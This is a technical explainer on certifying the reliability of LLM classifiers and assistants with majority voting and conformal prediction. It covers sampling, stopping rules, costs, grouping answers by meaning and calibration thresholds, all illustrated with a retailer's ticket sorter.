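Over the whole range of K, the error fell by a relative 28% on GSM8K and 35% on TruthfulQA, to about 4.6% and 2.2% with 20 calls. The last ten calls barely reduced it. The counts are small (on GSM8K, about nine fewer wrong answers out of 500), and the confidence intervals for neighbouring values of K overlap, so Mouzouni claims only an overall decrease. No improvement should be expected at K = 2, because if the two replies disagree, a random tie-break picks one of them, which is no better than making a single call.

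The last column shows why voting did so little on the other three benchmarks. On MMLU, about 15 of the 20 points of remaining error come from questions where the acceptable answer never appeared in 20 attempts, so voting could not select it. On BigBench, such questions account for 21 of the 23 points. The rest of the error comes mostly from questions where the acceptable answer appeared but lost the vote.

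Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found similarly small gains with many more samples. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, going from 10 samples to 100 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 61.6% to 62.2%, and that of the 1.5B version from 36.0% to 36.6%. The 18-point gain that made self-consistency famous came from an older model, whose reasoning errors were probably more varied.

Ten calls per ticket are therefore unlikely to give the retailer a much higher reliability level than one call would. The extra calls mainly supply the runners-up for the prediction set and show which tickets the sorter answers inconsistently. If the evaluator has labelled every answer group, the average share of acceptable replies across tickets is also an unbiased estimate of single-call accuracy, and it can be steadier than an estimate from one call per ticket.

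### Temperature and caches

At a temperature near zero, the ranking usually contains only one answer. At a high temperature more answers appear, but individual calls may be wrong more often. The evaluator should use whatever setting the sorter will run with, because a reliability level applies to a model in a particular configuration. In Mouzouni's runs, for example, GPT-5 mini was less accurate per sample than GPT-4.1 when it ran without extended thinking and with a 512-token limit covering both reasoning and answer.

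Certifying a vote at temperature 0.7 and then deploying single calls at temperature zero would be a mistake. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan cite evidence that always taking the most probable token beats random sampling when each method gets only one attempt. The deployed sorter could therefore do better or worse than certified.

Often the tester cannot control the randomness. For custom endpoints, Cohorte AI's TrustGate tool can be configured to leave the temperature unset and use whatever variation the endpoint produces. If the vendor's sorter is nearly deterministic, ten calls give little more information than one. The reliability level is still meaningful, but it is then just the accuracy of that one answer.

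Caches can also make replies agree artificially. Some services store each reply and return it when an identical request arrives, so ten calls yield ten copies of one answer. An evaluator should suspect caching if every ticket gets identically worded replies. Asking the vendor to bypass the cache during sampling helps, although a cache that will stay on in production is part of the system under test. The evaluator's own cache is useful for repeating an analysis without paying again, provided it stores the K replies to each ticket separately. Mouzouni re-ran the analysis from stored replies and reproduced the published figures exactly for 14 of 20 configurations.

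### Calls that are not independent

The bounds above assume that the K replies are independent. This is reasonable when each reply comes from a separate call to an unchanged model, with no memory shared between calls. Mouzouni notes that independence can fail if the model is updated partway through the sampling, if a judge model groups replies inconsistently, or because of the way the provider batches requests. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, add that it can also fail in designs where several replies continue from the same randomly drawn opening.

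If every pair of replies has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (K − 1)ρ) times what it would be for K independent replies. The replies are therefore worth only

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten calls are worth 3.6. As K grows the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here, so even a thousand calls could not be worth more than five independent ones.

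Mouzouni suggests replacing K with K_eff in the Hoeffding bound. This is a rule of thumb and can be badly wrong, because K_eff matches only the variance, while Hoeffding's inequality requires independence. Suppose all the replies to a ticket continue from one shared opening. Usually p is 0.7, but one opening in a hundred lowers it to 0.3 in favour of a single wrong answer. The vote will then be wrong at least about 1% of the time however many replies the evaluator draws, yet with enough replies the adjusted formula gives an upper bound below 0.01%.

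Correlation among a ticket's replies doesn't affect the conformal guarantee, provided the replies are correlated in the same way during calibration and in use. Calibration reduces each ticket and all its replies to one rank score, and the guarantee requires those scores to be exchangeable across tickets, however the replies within a ticket are related. Correlated replies give a poorer ranking, so acceptable answers tend to sit lower, the threshold rises and the prediction sets get larger. If the evaluator calibrates with separate calls but the live system draws all ten replies from one opening, the scores are no longer comparable. A model update halfway through the calibration set is also a problem, because the tickets before and after it differ.

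Using Claude Haiku 4.5, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured correlations between repeated calls on the same question of 0.435 on GSM8K and 0.480 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. These correlations are high because the model is nearly unanimous on some questions and scattered on others; they do not show that the calls influence each other. They do mean that extra calls per question add little information about the class as a whole. At 0.435, ten calls on one question are worth about as much as single calls on two questions, at least for measuring the model's average agreement with its own favoured answer. If calls are the only cost, the best allocation is one call on each of as many questions as possible. But labelling usually costs more than calls, so in practice it makes sense to get several replies from each labelled ticket.

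### Stopping early

A stopping rule ends sampling early to avoid queries that seem unnecessary, such as when the first several replies to a ticket are all "billing". The second version of Mouzouni's paper withdraws the first version's claim that a stopping rule cut API costs by about 50% with no loss of coverage.

A rule that checks after every reply whether to stop has many chances to stop on a lucky streak. A certified rule must keep the total probability of a false stop across all checks below a chosen level. In the second version of the paper, Mouzouni proves that its certified rule needs at least 53 unanimous replies to stop at a 5% error level, so it never stopped early with a budget of 20 replies.

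An uncertified heuristic does stop early. With the same budget of 20, it used an average of 9.9 to 10.5 samples per question for GPT-4.1 on four benchmarks, and 9.5 to 12.0 for the other models. The 50% saving in samples is relative to that full budget. But the main experiments used a fixed ten samples, and compared with that, the heuristic used between 1% fewer and 5% more for GPT-4.1. Coverage was essentially unchanged. The heuristic is still somewhat useful as a warning signal, because the questions that use up the whole budget are those where the top two answers are close.

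The figure of 53 is a property of one rule, and other certified rules can stop much sooner. The one Cordero-Encinar and Duncan propose keeps two running scores, one comparing the leading answer with the runner-up and one comparing it with all the remaining answers together. Each score starts at 1 and is multiplied up or down with each relevant reply. If the leader isn't really ahead, the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The rule stops when both scores have reached 20. With a uniform prior (one of the options they recommend), s replies in a row that confirm the leader bring a score to

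(2^(s+1) − 1) / (s + 1)

This is 18.1 after six confirmations and 31.9 after seven. Eight unanimous replies are enough, including the first, which only determines which answer is the leader. If the first reply counts against the leader in the comparison with all other answers, eleven are needed.

Stopping early saves few samples when the budget is small, because many questions don't produce unanimous replies. The expected number of samples is roughly 2(a + b)/(a − b)² × ln(1/ε), where a and b are the probabilities of the top two answers and ε is the permitted error. With ε at 5%, this gives about nine samples for a split of 0.9 to 0.1, and about 480 for 0.45 to 0.35. In Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's experiments on MATH-500, with a permitted error of 10%, the stopping rule used 9.7 and 9.9 samples out of a budget of 10 for the two Qwen models before any further training. Out of a budget of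 100, it used 75 and 87, with almost no change in accuracy.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, developed a rule that works even when nobody knows the full list of possible answers in advance. They also proved that, as the gap between the top two answers shrinks, any rule with the same guarantee needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to one over the square of the gap. They stress that certifying an answer as the system's most likely one does not certify that it is correct. In the earlier example with 0.45 against 0.35, a certified rule would eventually stop and certify the wrong queue as the most likely answer.

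Stopping rules used in practice tend to lack the guarantee. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes a popular one from 2023, which uses the vote counts of the top two answers to calculate a Bayesian probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited sampling. At a 95% setting, it stops after four unanimous replies. If two answers are equally likely, the first four replies agree one time in eight, so the rule selects a winner far more than 5% of the time. *BARS* (2026) offers both a certified mode and a "practical" mode without a guarantee, and its experiments with language models use the practical one.

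An uncertified rule is acceptable for a conformal certificate, because coverage depends only on calibration and live use following the same rule. Suppose the evaluator calibrates with ten replies per ticket, but the live system stops after four that agree. On some tickets, the live system never draws a later reply that would have added a second queue to the ranking. The live scores then follow a different distribution from the calibration scores, so the guarantee no longer applies. Calibrating with 20 calls and running with five causes the same problem.

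It also matters who applies the rule. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider who bills for each answer and decides when to stop can generate extra answers while making each one look necessary. An evaluator can avoid this by requesting the answers one at a time and counting them itself.

### What a run costs

The number of calls is the number of tickets times K, plus any calls to a judge model. Mouzouni estimates that ten samples for every calibration and test question cost at most $84 for GPT-4.1 on all five benchmarks, and $2.60 for GPT-4.1-nano on two. Actual costs were three to four times lower because the estimate assumed longer questions and answers than the benchmarks contained. At the same prices, ten samples for each of the retailer's 199 calibration tickets would take 1,990 calls and cost at most about $5. A custom system that searches documents or runs several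 models can cost far more per call. At $0.03 per call, the figure in Cohorte AI's sample configuration, the same run would cost about $60.

Users who budget with TrustGate should check its cost estimates. The sample estimate on Cohorte AI's package page lists 120 questions with ten samples each as 600 requests for $0.53, because it still assumes that early stopping halves the number of requests. Based on the revised paper, a user should expect closer to 1,200 requests and $1.06.

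A retailer pays for an evaluation only once until the system changes, but voting in production multiplies the cost of every ticket by K. Ten calls reduced GPT-4.1's error by at most two percentage points on all five benchmarks, so the retailer may prefer to run the sorter with a single call. In that case, it should certify the accuracy of a single call rather than that of the vote.

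## Grouping answers that mean the same thing

Queue names are easy to compare, but many systems answer in sentences. Suppose the retailer also runs an assistant that answers customers' questions in its own words. The evaluator asks it ten times how long a customer has to return a parcel. The correct answer is 30 days.

| Reply | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "14 days" | 3 | 14 days |
| "Two weeks" | 1 | 14 days |
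| "30 days" | 1 | 30 days |
| "Thirty days." | 1 | 30 days |
| "You have 30 days from delivery." | 1 | 30 days |
| "Within 30 days of receiving it" | 1 | 30 days |
| "Up to 30 days after it arrives" | 1 | 30 days |
| "I'm not sure, please check our website." | 1 | no answer |

If the evaluator counts only identical texts as the same answer, "14 days" wins with three votes, because every other text appears once. When the evaluator groups the answers by meaning instead, "30 days" wins by five votes to four, and the question's rank score is 1.

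Mouzouni explains that grouping helps because it gives the acceptable answer the combined probability of all its wordings, rather than only that of its most common wording. In the Hoeffding bound on the vote, raising this probability, p, from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the number of calls needed for a 1% error from 231 to 58.

Grouping also combines differently worded versions of the same wrong answer, so it doesn't always improve the vote. If four correct replies had been identical and six others had given the same wrong answer, each in different words, grouping would have turned a correct vote into a wrong one.

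### Parsing numbers, options and code results

When answers have a fixed form, a program with fixed rules can group them. It extracts a number, date or label from each reply, standardises units and formatting, and compares the results. Mouzouni assigns replies the program can't read to a separate class.

TrustGate's *Canonicalization* page gives examples of how the tool groups answers. The number parser turns "The answer is $42.50" into 42.5 and "About 15% of the population" into 0.15. The option parser looks first for a phrase such as "the answer is (B)", then for a letter at the start or end of the reply, then for a letter standing alone.

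These rules make predictable mistakes. If the number parser finds no marked answer, it takes the last number in the text, so "You have 30 days, and refunds take 5" would probably become 5. The option parser recognizes only the letters A to E, so it is unsuitable for a test with ten options. Reading a sample of parsed replies next to the originals should reveal such problems quickly.

For code, the evaluator can run each program and group the programs by outcome. On HumanEval, Mouzouni put all programs that passed the unit tests in one group, however different their code, and made a separate group for each type of failure, such as a syntax error or a timeout. But this also pools the votes of unrelated wrong programs. If four programs pass and six fail the same check with six different wrong outputs, the failures form the largest group and win the vote. The evaluator also needs unit tests for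 every new case as well as the calibration set. Running model-written programs is dangerous, so TrustGate's core package no longer does it. Users have to supply their own isolated environment.

### Clustering by similarity

An evaluator can group free-text replies with an embedding model, which turns each reply into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The evaluator calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and links the pairs above a chosen threshold. All replies connected by links form a group. TrustGate instead uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and puts outliers in groups of their own.

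The right threshold depends on the embedding model and the language. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.75, chosen after native speakers evaluated the results.

A bigger problem is that similar texts can disagree. "You have 30 days from delivery" and "You have 14 days from delivery" share a subject and nearly all their words. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the similarity embeddings measure is only a proxy for having the same meaning. Links can also form chains, in which each reply resembles the next but the first and last have different meanings.

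### Two-way entailment

In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar used a stricter test for semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Their test groups two answers together only if each entails, or implies, the other. "30 days, but only for unworn items" entails "there is a time limit", but not the other way round, so these two answers belong in separate groups.

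In this procedure, a small language model trained for the task labels each ordered pair of replies as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program takes the replies one at a time and adds each to the existing group it matches, or starts a new group if there is no match. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability, or its share of the replies when the model's probabilities are hidden. For the ten replies about returns, the entropy is 1.97 (with natural logarithms) if every distinct text is its own group and 0.94 after grouping by meaning.

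A 2024 version by the same three researchers and Jannik Kossen asked GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. Some later methods, such as kernel language entropy, use degrees of similarity instead of definite groups, so they can't supply a rank score, which requires such groups. McCabe and colleagues keep the groups and estimate how many more meanings the model might produce. One formula they build on estimates the total number of possible answers as kn/(n − f), where n is the number of replies, k the number of groups and f the number of groups seen only once. In the returns example, it gives about 27 possible answers before grouping and about three afterwards, so poor grouping would badly distort the estimate. Some recent work, such as *SENECA* (2026), still uses the original grouping procedure.

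The entropy itself can help decide when a system should abstain, but for a certificate only the grouping step matters.

### What to ask a judge model

A general-purpose language model can also help with the grouping. In the mode TrustGate recommends for open-ended answers, a cheap model shortens each reply to its core answer, so that "The capital of France is Paris" and "I believe it's Paris" both become "paris". A program then groups identical results. This works as long as the model shortens equivalent replies in the same way. If it shortens one reply to "30 days" and another to "thirty days", the program puts them in separate groups.

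Alternatively, the judge can compare replies in pairs. Ten replies make 45 pairs, or 90 checks if the judge tests entailment in both directions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses one prompt that lists all the replies and tells the judge to give each a group number, ignoring expressions of doubt such as "I guess". For 199 calibration questions with ten replies each, extraction takes 1,990 calls, checking every pair in both directions takes 17,910, and listing the replies takes 199.

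All three designs in effect group replies that say the same thing. TrustGate also has a mode in which the judge labels each reply "correct" or "incorrect" instead, as Mouzouni's judge did on TruthfulQA. This brings the judge's false approvals into the vote and pools all the wrong answers, however different they are. The prediction set then contains verdicts instead of candidate answers, so a clerk handling a single case learns little from it. This mode is suitable only when a verdict is all that anyone needs.

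### Splitting and merging errors

A splitting error puts replies with the same meaning into different groups, as when exact text comparison separates "Yale" from "Yale University". A merging error puts replies with different meanings into the same group. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested an entailment model that made this error by treating "kiwano" and "kiwi", two different fruits, as equivalent.

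McCabe and colleagues measured both kinds of error together. With help from GPT-4-turbo, they wrote 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a continent, and collected 100 replies to each from GPT-4o-mini. A person then grouped the replies. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person about whether two replies belong together.

| Grouping method | Questions whose replies had several meanings | Questions whose replies all meant the same |
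|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 80% |
| Two-way entailment, small specialised model | 85% | 89% |
| Embeddings, strictest threshold tested | 82% | 77% |
| Embeddings, loosest threshold tested | 66% | 76% |
| Embeddings with HDBSCAN | 69% | 60% |

The small entailment model did at least as well as the general-purpose judge, at lower cost. HDBSCAN, the algorithm in TrustGate's embedding mode, did badly, but TrustGate uses a different embedding model and normally clusters about ten replies instead of 100. Newer judges may do better than GPT-4o-mini.

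Other audits found fewer errors, but they used different tasks and ways of counting. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for groups formed by a larger entailment model on short answers. Claude 4.5 checked the groups and people reviewed its verdicts. In most of the errors, replies that all meant "I don't know" were split into separate groups. A rule that puts every refusal into one group would remove many of these errors.

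Chejarla audited only pairs of answers that a small entailment model had merged. Of 200 chosen at random, 175 merges were acceptable, nine were debatable and 16 were clearly wrong, an error rate of 8% according to a single rater. Ten of the 16 were pairs of short names from trivia answers. Replacing exact text matching with this model also made disagreement between answers slightly worse at revealing mistakes. The chance that a wrong answer looked more doubtful than a right one fell by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the method. Chejarla didn't test whether the bad merges caused the drop. For answers of a word or two, an evaluator should therefore try normalised text matching first.

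The size of the judge may matter less than expected. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters on deciding whether an answer matched a reference, and their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. The smaller judge was usually stricter, rejecting rewordings that were less obvious. If used to group answers, it would probably split them into more groups.

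### When the order of comparison matters

Sameness of meaning ought to be transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds this property into its definition of grouping by meaning, but actual verdicts on pairs of answers aren't always transitive.

Chejarla gives the example of a date rule that ignores missing parts, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. Suppose the retailer's assistant is asked ten times when a parcel left the warehouse, and it answers "3 March" four times, "17 March" five times and "March" once. The program compares each reply with the first member of each existing group, in the order the groups were created. If "March" comes first, all ten replies join its group. If "3 March" comes first, "March" joins that group and the vote is tied at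 five each. If "17 March" comes first, "March" joins that group instead and "17 March" wins six to four.

The conformal guarantee still holds when the grouping depends on the order of the replies, provided the evaluator draws and groups replies the same way in calibration and in live use. The order only adds noise to the ranking, but that noise can decide close votes, so it is worth reducing. Converting each reply to a standard form before comparing avoids the problem, because string equality is transitive. With pairwise verdicts, the evaluator can require a new reply to match every member of a group instead of just one, which prevents chains but produces more splits. Chejarla avoids forming groups by comparing every other answer with one fixed answer, which is enough to detect disagreement but doesn't give a full ranking.

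### Do grouping errors only make the sets larger?

Mouzouni argues that coverage stays valid despite any grouping errors, and that the errors enlarge the prediction sets instead. This is right for errors that split acceptable answers. If the five "30 days" replies are split into groups of three and two, "14 days" ranks first with four votes and the rank score rises to 2. Enough cases like this raise the threshold and enlarge the sets.

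Merging replies with different meanings can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. Mouzouni's definition requires replies with the same meaning to share a group, but it doesn't require replies with different meanings to be in separate groups. A rule that puts every reply into one group therefore satisfies it. The answer key's entry falls into that group too, so every case scores 1 and the sets are as small as they can be. With 199 calibration cases, the reliability level is 199/200, or 99.5%, even if the assistant is always wrong.

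The guarantee still holds in this example, but only for groups as the evaluator scored them. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) states coverage for "answer units", the groups that replies form, instead of for the text of a reply. If six replies of "14 days" and four of "30 days" land in one group, the group scores 1 because it contains an acceptable answer. But if the assistant displays the group's most common wording, the customer reads "14 days".

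A few such cases can change a release decision. Suppose the top group's displayed answer is acceptable for 170 of 199 calibration questions. For another 16, the top group contains an acceptable answer but the displayed one is wrong. Scoring by groups gives a reliability level of 186/200, or 93%, so with a 90% target the threshold is 1. But customers would see an acceptable answer only about 85% of the time.

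Scoring the text displayed for each group, rather than the group itself, closes the gap. Before calibration, the evaluator fixes a rule for choosing that text, which could be the most frequent wording, the reply closest to all the others, or a summary written by a model. The evaluator then labels the chosen text. The rank score is the position of the first group whose displayed text is acceptable. If there is none, the score is the position of the abstention flag, even if a group contains an acceptable reply.

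The same conformal argument applies to these scores, because the evaluator computes them in the same way for every case. The guarantee is now that the set displays an acceptable text or carries the flag, and it holds only if the live system uses the same grouping and display rules. The rule adds little labelling, since a reviewer reads one text per group anyway. A stricter version counts a group as acceptable only if all its members are. This protects users whichever member they see, but reviewers have to read more.

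An audit can show how large the gap might be for an existing certificate. The evaluator randomly samples cases with a rank score of 1 and reads every distinct wording in each case's top group. If none of 100 sampled groups mixes acceptable and unacceptable replies, then with 95% confidence at most about 3% of all such groups do. If a substantial share are mixed, the evaluator should recompute the scores from the displayed texts.

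### What the ablation tested

Mouzouni calculated GPT-4.1's prediction sets with and without grouping, at a 90% target. Grouping made the average set 38.9% smaller on BigBench (1.10 answers instead of 1.81) and 21.0% smaller on MMLU. It made no difference on TruthfulQA, where the judge's verdicts had no differences in wording to remove.

BigBench and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, so the reductions in set size come from recognising the same option in different phrasings. The paper didn't use embedding clusters, two-way entailment or a judge of equivalence on any of its five benchmarks. Its results support parsing option names carefully, but they don't show how well any method would group the sentences that the retailer's assistant writes. Smaller sets also don't prove that the grouping is better, because merging answers with different meanings shrinks the sets too.

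### Checking that the groups are stable

Mouzouni proposes three checks. In the first, the evaluator resamples a question's K replies, groups them again and compares the new grouping with the original. The comparison uses the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of replies that the groupings both put together or both keep apart, and corrects for agreement by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Mouzouni requires a score of at least 0.8.

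With ten replies, that is demanding. If regrouping the returns example moves one of the five "30 days" replies into its own group, the index falls to 0.79, even though "30 days" still ties for first place. It therefore makes sense to average the index over many questions and to record how often the winning group changes.

The second check, for embeddings, is to move the similarity threshold slightly up and down and confirm that the same group wins. The third is to read a random sample of groups, looking for replies that were merged despite differing in meaning or separated despite meaning the same thing. This check is the most important because a method can be stable but wrong, as with a model that always merges kiwano with kiwi and would still score 1 on the Rand index.

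### A judge from the same model family

If the grouping judge and the system under test come from the same model family, they may make the same mistakes. A model that confuses two fruits might give both names as answers and then, as judge, treat them as equivalent. The judge would then wrongly merge answers in exactly the cases where the system is wrong.

Mouzouni argues that the risk was limited on TruthfulQA because the judge, at temperature zero, behaved like a fixed rule, but a fixed rule can be consistently biased. The similar raw coverage across model families provides no direct evidence about a judge that only compares meanings, because the judge was grading correctness.

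Chejarla tested eight models on six tasks. When a model's main answer was wrong, a second sample from the same model repeated the same wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task. A model of similar size from another family gave that wrong answer only 19% to 44% of the time. These experiments tested answering questions, not grouping replies, but if judging equivalence draws on the same knowledge, a judge from another family should share fewer of the system's mistakes.

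The retailer can test this on the replies it has already stored. It can group them once with a judge from the assistant's model family and once with a judge from another, then have a person read the cases where the winning group differs. A person also needs to read a random sample of the cases where the judges agree, since both judges could make the same mistake.

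## Calibrating: from the rank of the right answer to a guaranteed set

Calibration turns the rankings of answer groups into the threshold M, the number of top entries to return for a new ticket.

### The algorithm on 99 tickets

The evaluator computes the rank score of each of the n labelled cases, breaking ties between equally frequent groups at random. A case with no acceptable reply gets the position of the abstention flag, one place after the last observed group. For an error tolerance α, the threshold M is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The evaluator then samples, groups and ranks replies for a new case in the same way, and its set is the first M entries, with the flag counted as an entry.

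Suppose the retailer labels 99 tickets, draws ten replies to each and tolerates an error rate of 10%.

| Result of the ten replies | Tickets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent group acceptable | 84 | 1 |
| First acceptable group in second place | 8 | 2 |
| First acceptable group in third place | 2 | 3 |
| No acceptable reply, all ten agree | 3 | 2 |
| No acceptable reply, two groups | 2 | 3 |

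The sorted list has 84 ones, 11 twos and four threes. Here k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the 90th score is a 2, so M is 2. The same scores give the reliability level, 84/100.

### Why the guarantee holds

If we also knew the acceptable queues for a 100th ticket from the same stream, we could score it and rank all 100 scores from lowest to highest, breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, the new ticket is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places, so it is among the first 90 with probability 90/100.

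If the new ticket is among the first k, its score can't exceed M. Otherwise the k calibration scores at or below M would all stand ahead of it, which would put it in place k + 1 or later. Therefore

probability that the new score ≤ M ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where the last step holds because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A score of M or less means either that the set contains an acceptable group, or that no sample did and the set carries the flag. This is the coverage-or-abstain guarantee. The proof never uses the sorter's accuracy, so it applies equally to good and bad sorters.

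The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and the retailer has only one. With 99 cases and a score without ties, true coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points across calibration sets. Mouzouni gives a cruder bound that holds for any score. With 95% confidence, coverage is at most √(ln 20/(2n)) below the target, which is 12 points for 99 cases and 8 points for 250.

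### The lowest error rate that n cases can support

The k-th score exists only if k is no larger than n, which requires α ≥ 1/(n + 1). With 99 tickets, the lowest possible α is 1%. If the retailer asked for an error rate of 0.5%, k would be 99.5 rounded up to 100, but there are only 99 calibration scores. The new ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all 99 calibration tickets, ties aside, and the calibration set can't show how much higher.

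A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least nine labelled cases, 95% needs 19, 99% needs 99 and 99.9% needs 999. With only nine cases, M is the highest of the nine scores, so one odd ticket can determine it. Mouzouni had 82 calibration problems for HumanEval, so the limit was 1.2% and a 99% guarantee was impossible. When the requested error rate is below the limit, Mouzouni's procedure uses the highest calibration score, and the guarantee weakens to n/(n + 1), which is 98.8% here.

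### Why ties make the sets too cautious

If no two scores were equal, coverage would also have an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 99 tickets, coverage would then lie between 90% and 91%. But rank scores often tie, because they are whole numbers and most are 1. A threshold of 1 would cover 84 of the 99 tickets, which is too few. Raising it to 2 adds all 11 tickets that score 2, although only six were needed to reach 90.

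On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's coverage was 95.6% against a target of 90%. A score without ties would have overshot by at most 0.2 points on average. An evaluator could remove the excess by randomising, which in the ticket example means returning the second entry for only about six tickets in 11. Mouzouni prefers the simpler fixed rule. With randomising, a clerk would also struggle to understand why two identical tickets came with lists of different lengths.

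Whole-number thresholds also change abruptly. If 90 of the 99 tickets had scored 1, M would be 1 and no set would carry the flag, but with 89, M is 2. Mouzouni repeated the random split into calibration and test questions 100 times for each of six combinations of model and benchmark. The threshold never changed in five of them. In the sixth, GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, it was 1 in 82 splits and 2 in the other 18.

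### What the abstention flag costs

A set that contains the flag excludes no possible answer. The flag stands for every answer the system didn't give, and it ranks after all the observed groups, so a set that contains it also contains every answer the system gave. For a sorter with five queues, {billing, flag} means billing or any of the other four, so it counts as a success whichever queue is right.

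With M = 2, the flag appears on a ticket only when all ten replies agree, and it always appears then. Suppose that 70 of the 84 tickets with an acceptable top answer were unanimous. Together with the three unanimous failures, that makes 73 flagged sets out of 99, and the flag was unnecessary on 70 of them. The other 26 sets list two queues each, and 22 of them contain an acceptable queue. Coverage-or-abstain is therefore 95 out of 99, or 96%, but among the 26 sets that rule anything out, coverage is only 85%.

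The flag is also a poor warning. In this example, 4% of the flagged sets (three of 73) lack an acceptable queue, compared with 15% of the unflagged ones (four of 26). A clerk who checked only the flagged tickets would be checking the more reliable group.

Mouzouni calls the flag "blunt". The table shows how often it appeared in GPT-4.1's prediction sets at a 90% target. The HumanEval row uses the re-run of the stored programs.

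| Benchmark | M | Raw coverage | Coverage-or-abstain | Sets with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0% |
| MMLU | 2 | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| BigBench | 2 | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 72.0% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

The MMLU rates imply that 71 of the 443 flagged sets (16%) had no acceptable answer, as did 10 of the 57 unflagged sets (18%). The flag was therefore almost no help in judging whether the set for a particular question contained an acceptable answer. When the threshold is above 1, Mouzouni advises relying on raw coverage and the reliability level instead of the flag.

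Mouzouni also treats a smaller average set size, not counting the flag, as a sign of a better system. This works within the GPT-4.1 family, though the differences are small. On MMLU the average was 1.11 for GPT-4.1, 1.12 for the mini version and 1.17 for nano. But the measure can mislead when the systems come from different families. Llama 4 Maverick's sets on MMLU averaged 1.12 answers and Mistral Small's 1.32, yet Mistral Small had the higher reliability level, 78% to 67%. Maverick's wrong answers were probably more consistent than Mistral Small's, and a unanimous wrong answer produces a set of size one.

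### The floor set by a finite sample of answers

If none of the ten replies is acceptable, no list drawn from them can contain an acceptable answer. Without a flag, the usual convention is to score such a case as infinity, as Su and colleagues do and as Cohorte AI's *Concepts* page for TrustGate does.

In the example, the sorted list then has 84 ones, eight twos, two threes and five infinities. The 90th score is still 2, so the sets contain the same queues as before. But a score of 2 or less now means that the set contains an acceptable queue, so the 90% guarantee applies to raw coverage. Strictly, the new ticket also counts as a success whenever the calibration set yields an infinite threshold, but that would be rare for this sorter. The retailer gets a stronger guarantee by leaving the flag out. It makes sense to calculate the threshold both ways and use the flag only if the threshold without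 it is infinite.

That happens once ten of the 99 tickets have no acceptable reply, because fewer than 90 scores are then finite. In general, if m calibration cases have no acceptable reply, the threshold is finite only when

α ≥ (m + 1)/(n + 1)

With m = 5 this gives 6%, and with m = 0 it reduces to the earlier limit of 1/(n + 1). *SConU* (2025), which develops a conformal method for language models, and *Beyond Surface Statistics*, by Wang and colleagues, both put the floor at m/(n + 1), or 5% here. At exactly 5%, however, k is 95 and only 94 scores are finite, so the usable floor is (m + 1)/(n + 1), or 6%.

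Labelling more tickets won't lower the floor much, because as n grows the floor approaches the share of cases for which the system produces no acceptable answer in K attempts. Lowering that share takes more replies per case or a better system. GPT-4.1 gave no acceptable answer in 20 attempts on 15.2% of the MMLU questions, so no calibration method could have raised raw coverage above 84.8% with those replies. The sets' raw coverage was within one percentage point of that limit.

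In a small calibration set, a few questions without an acceptable reply can make the threshold infinite. At TrustGate's default α of 5%, k is 49 for 50 labelled questions, so two such questions are enough. The worked example on the *Concepts* page has 50 questions and "a few" infinite scores.

In ConU, Wang and colleagues avoid infinite scores by extending their assumption of at least one correct reply to the calibration cases. If the retailer drops its five failures, n is 94, k is 86 and M is still 2. But the 90% guarantee then covers only tickets whose replies include an acceptable queue. If 5% of tickets have no such reply, the guarantee for all tickets is about 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. At GPT-4.1's failure rate on MMLU, it would be 76%.

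The ConU paper defends the assumption by arguing that no calibration case violates it, so a new case should violate it with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This argument fails if the evaluator has removed cases that violated the assumption, because the remaining cases are no longer exchangeable with new ones. *Beyond Surface Statistics* keeps such cases in the calibration set for this reason.

### Ranks compared with frequencies

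The rank score does not reflect the size of the lead. A group with nine of ten replies ranks first, and so does a group with four of ten if no other group is larger. With M = 2, both tickets get a list of two, even though the runner-up has little support in the first case and a lot in the second.

Two standard scores use the frequencies themselves. LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier) scores an answer as 1 minus its share of the replies. If seven of ten replies say billing and three say account access, billing scores 0.3 and account access 0.7. APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds the shares of all higher-ranked answers to a random fraction of the answer's own share, so billing scores between 0 and 0.7 and account access between 0.7 and 1. Under both methods, an answer that never appeared scores 1. Both return every observed answer that scores at most τ, a calibrated threshold.

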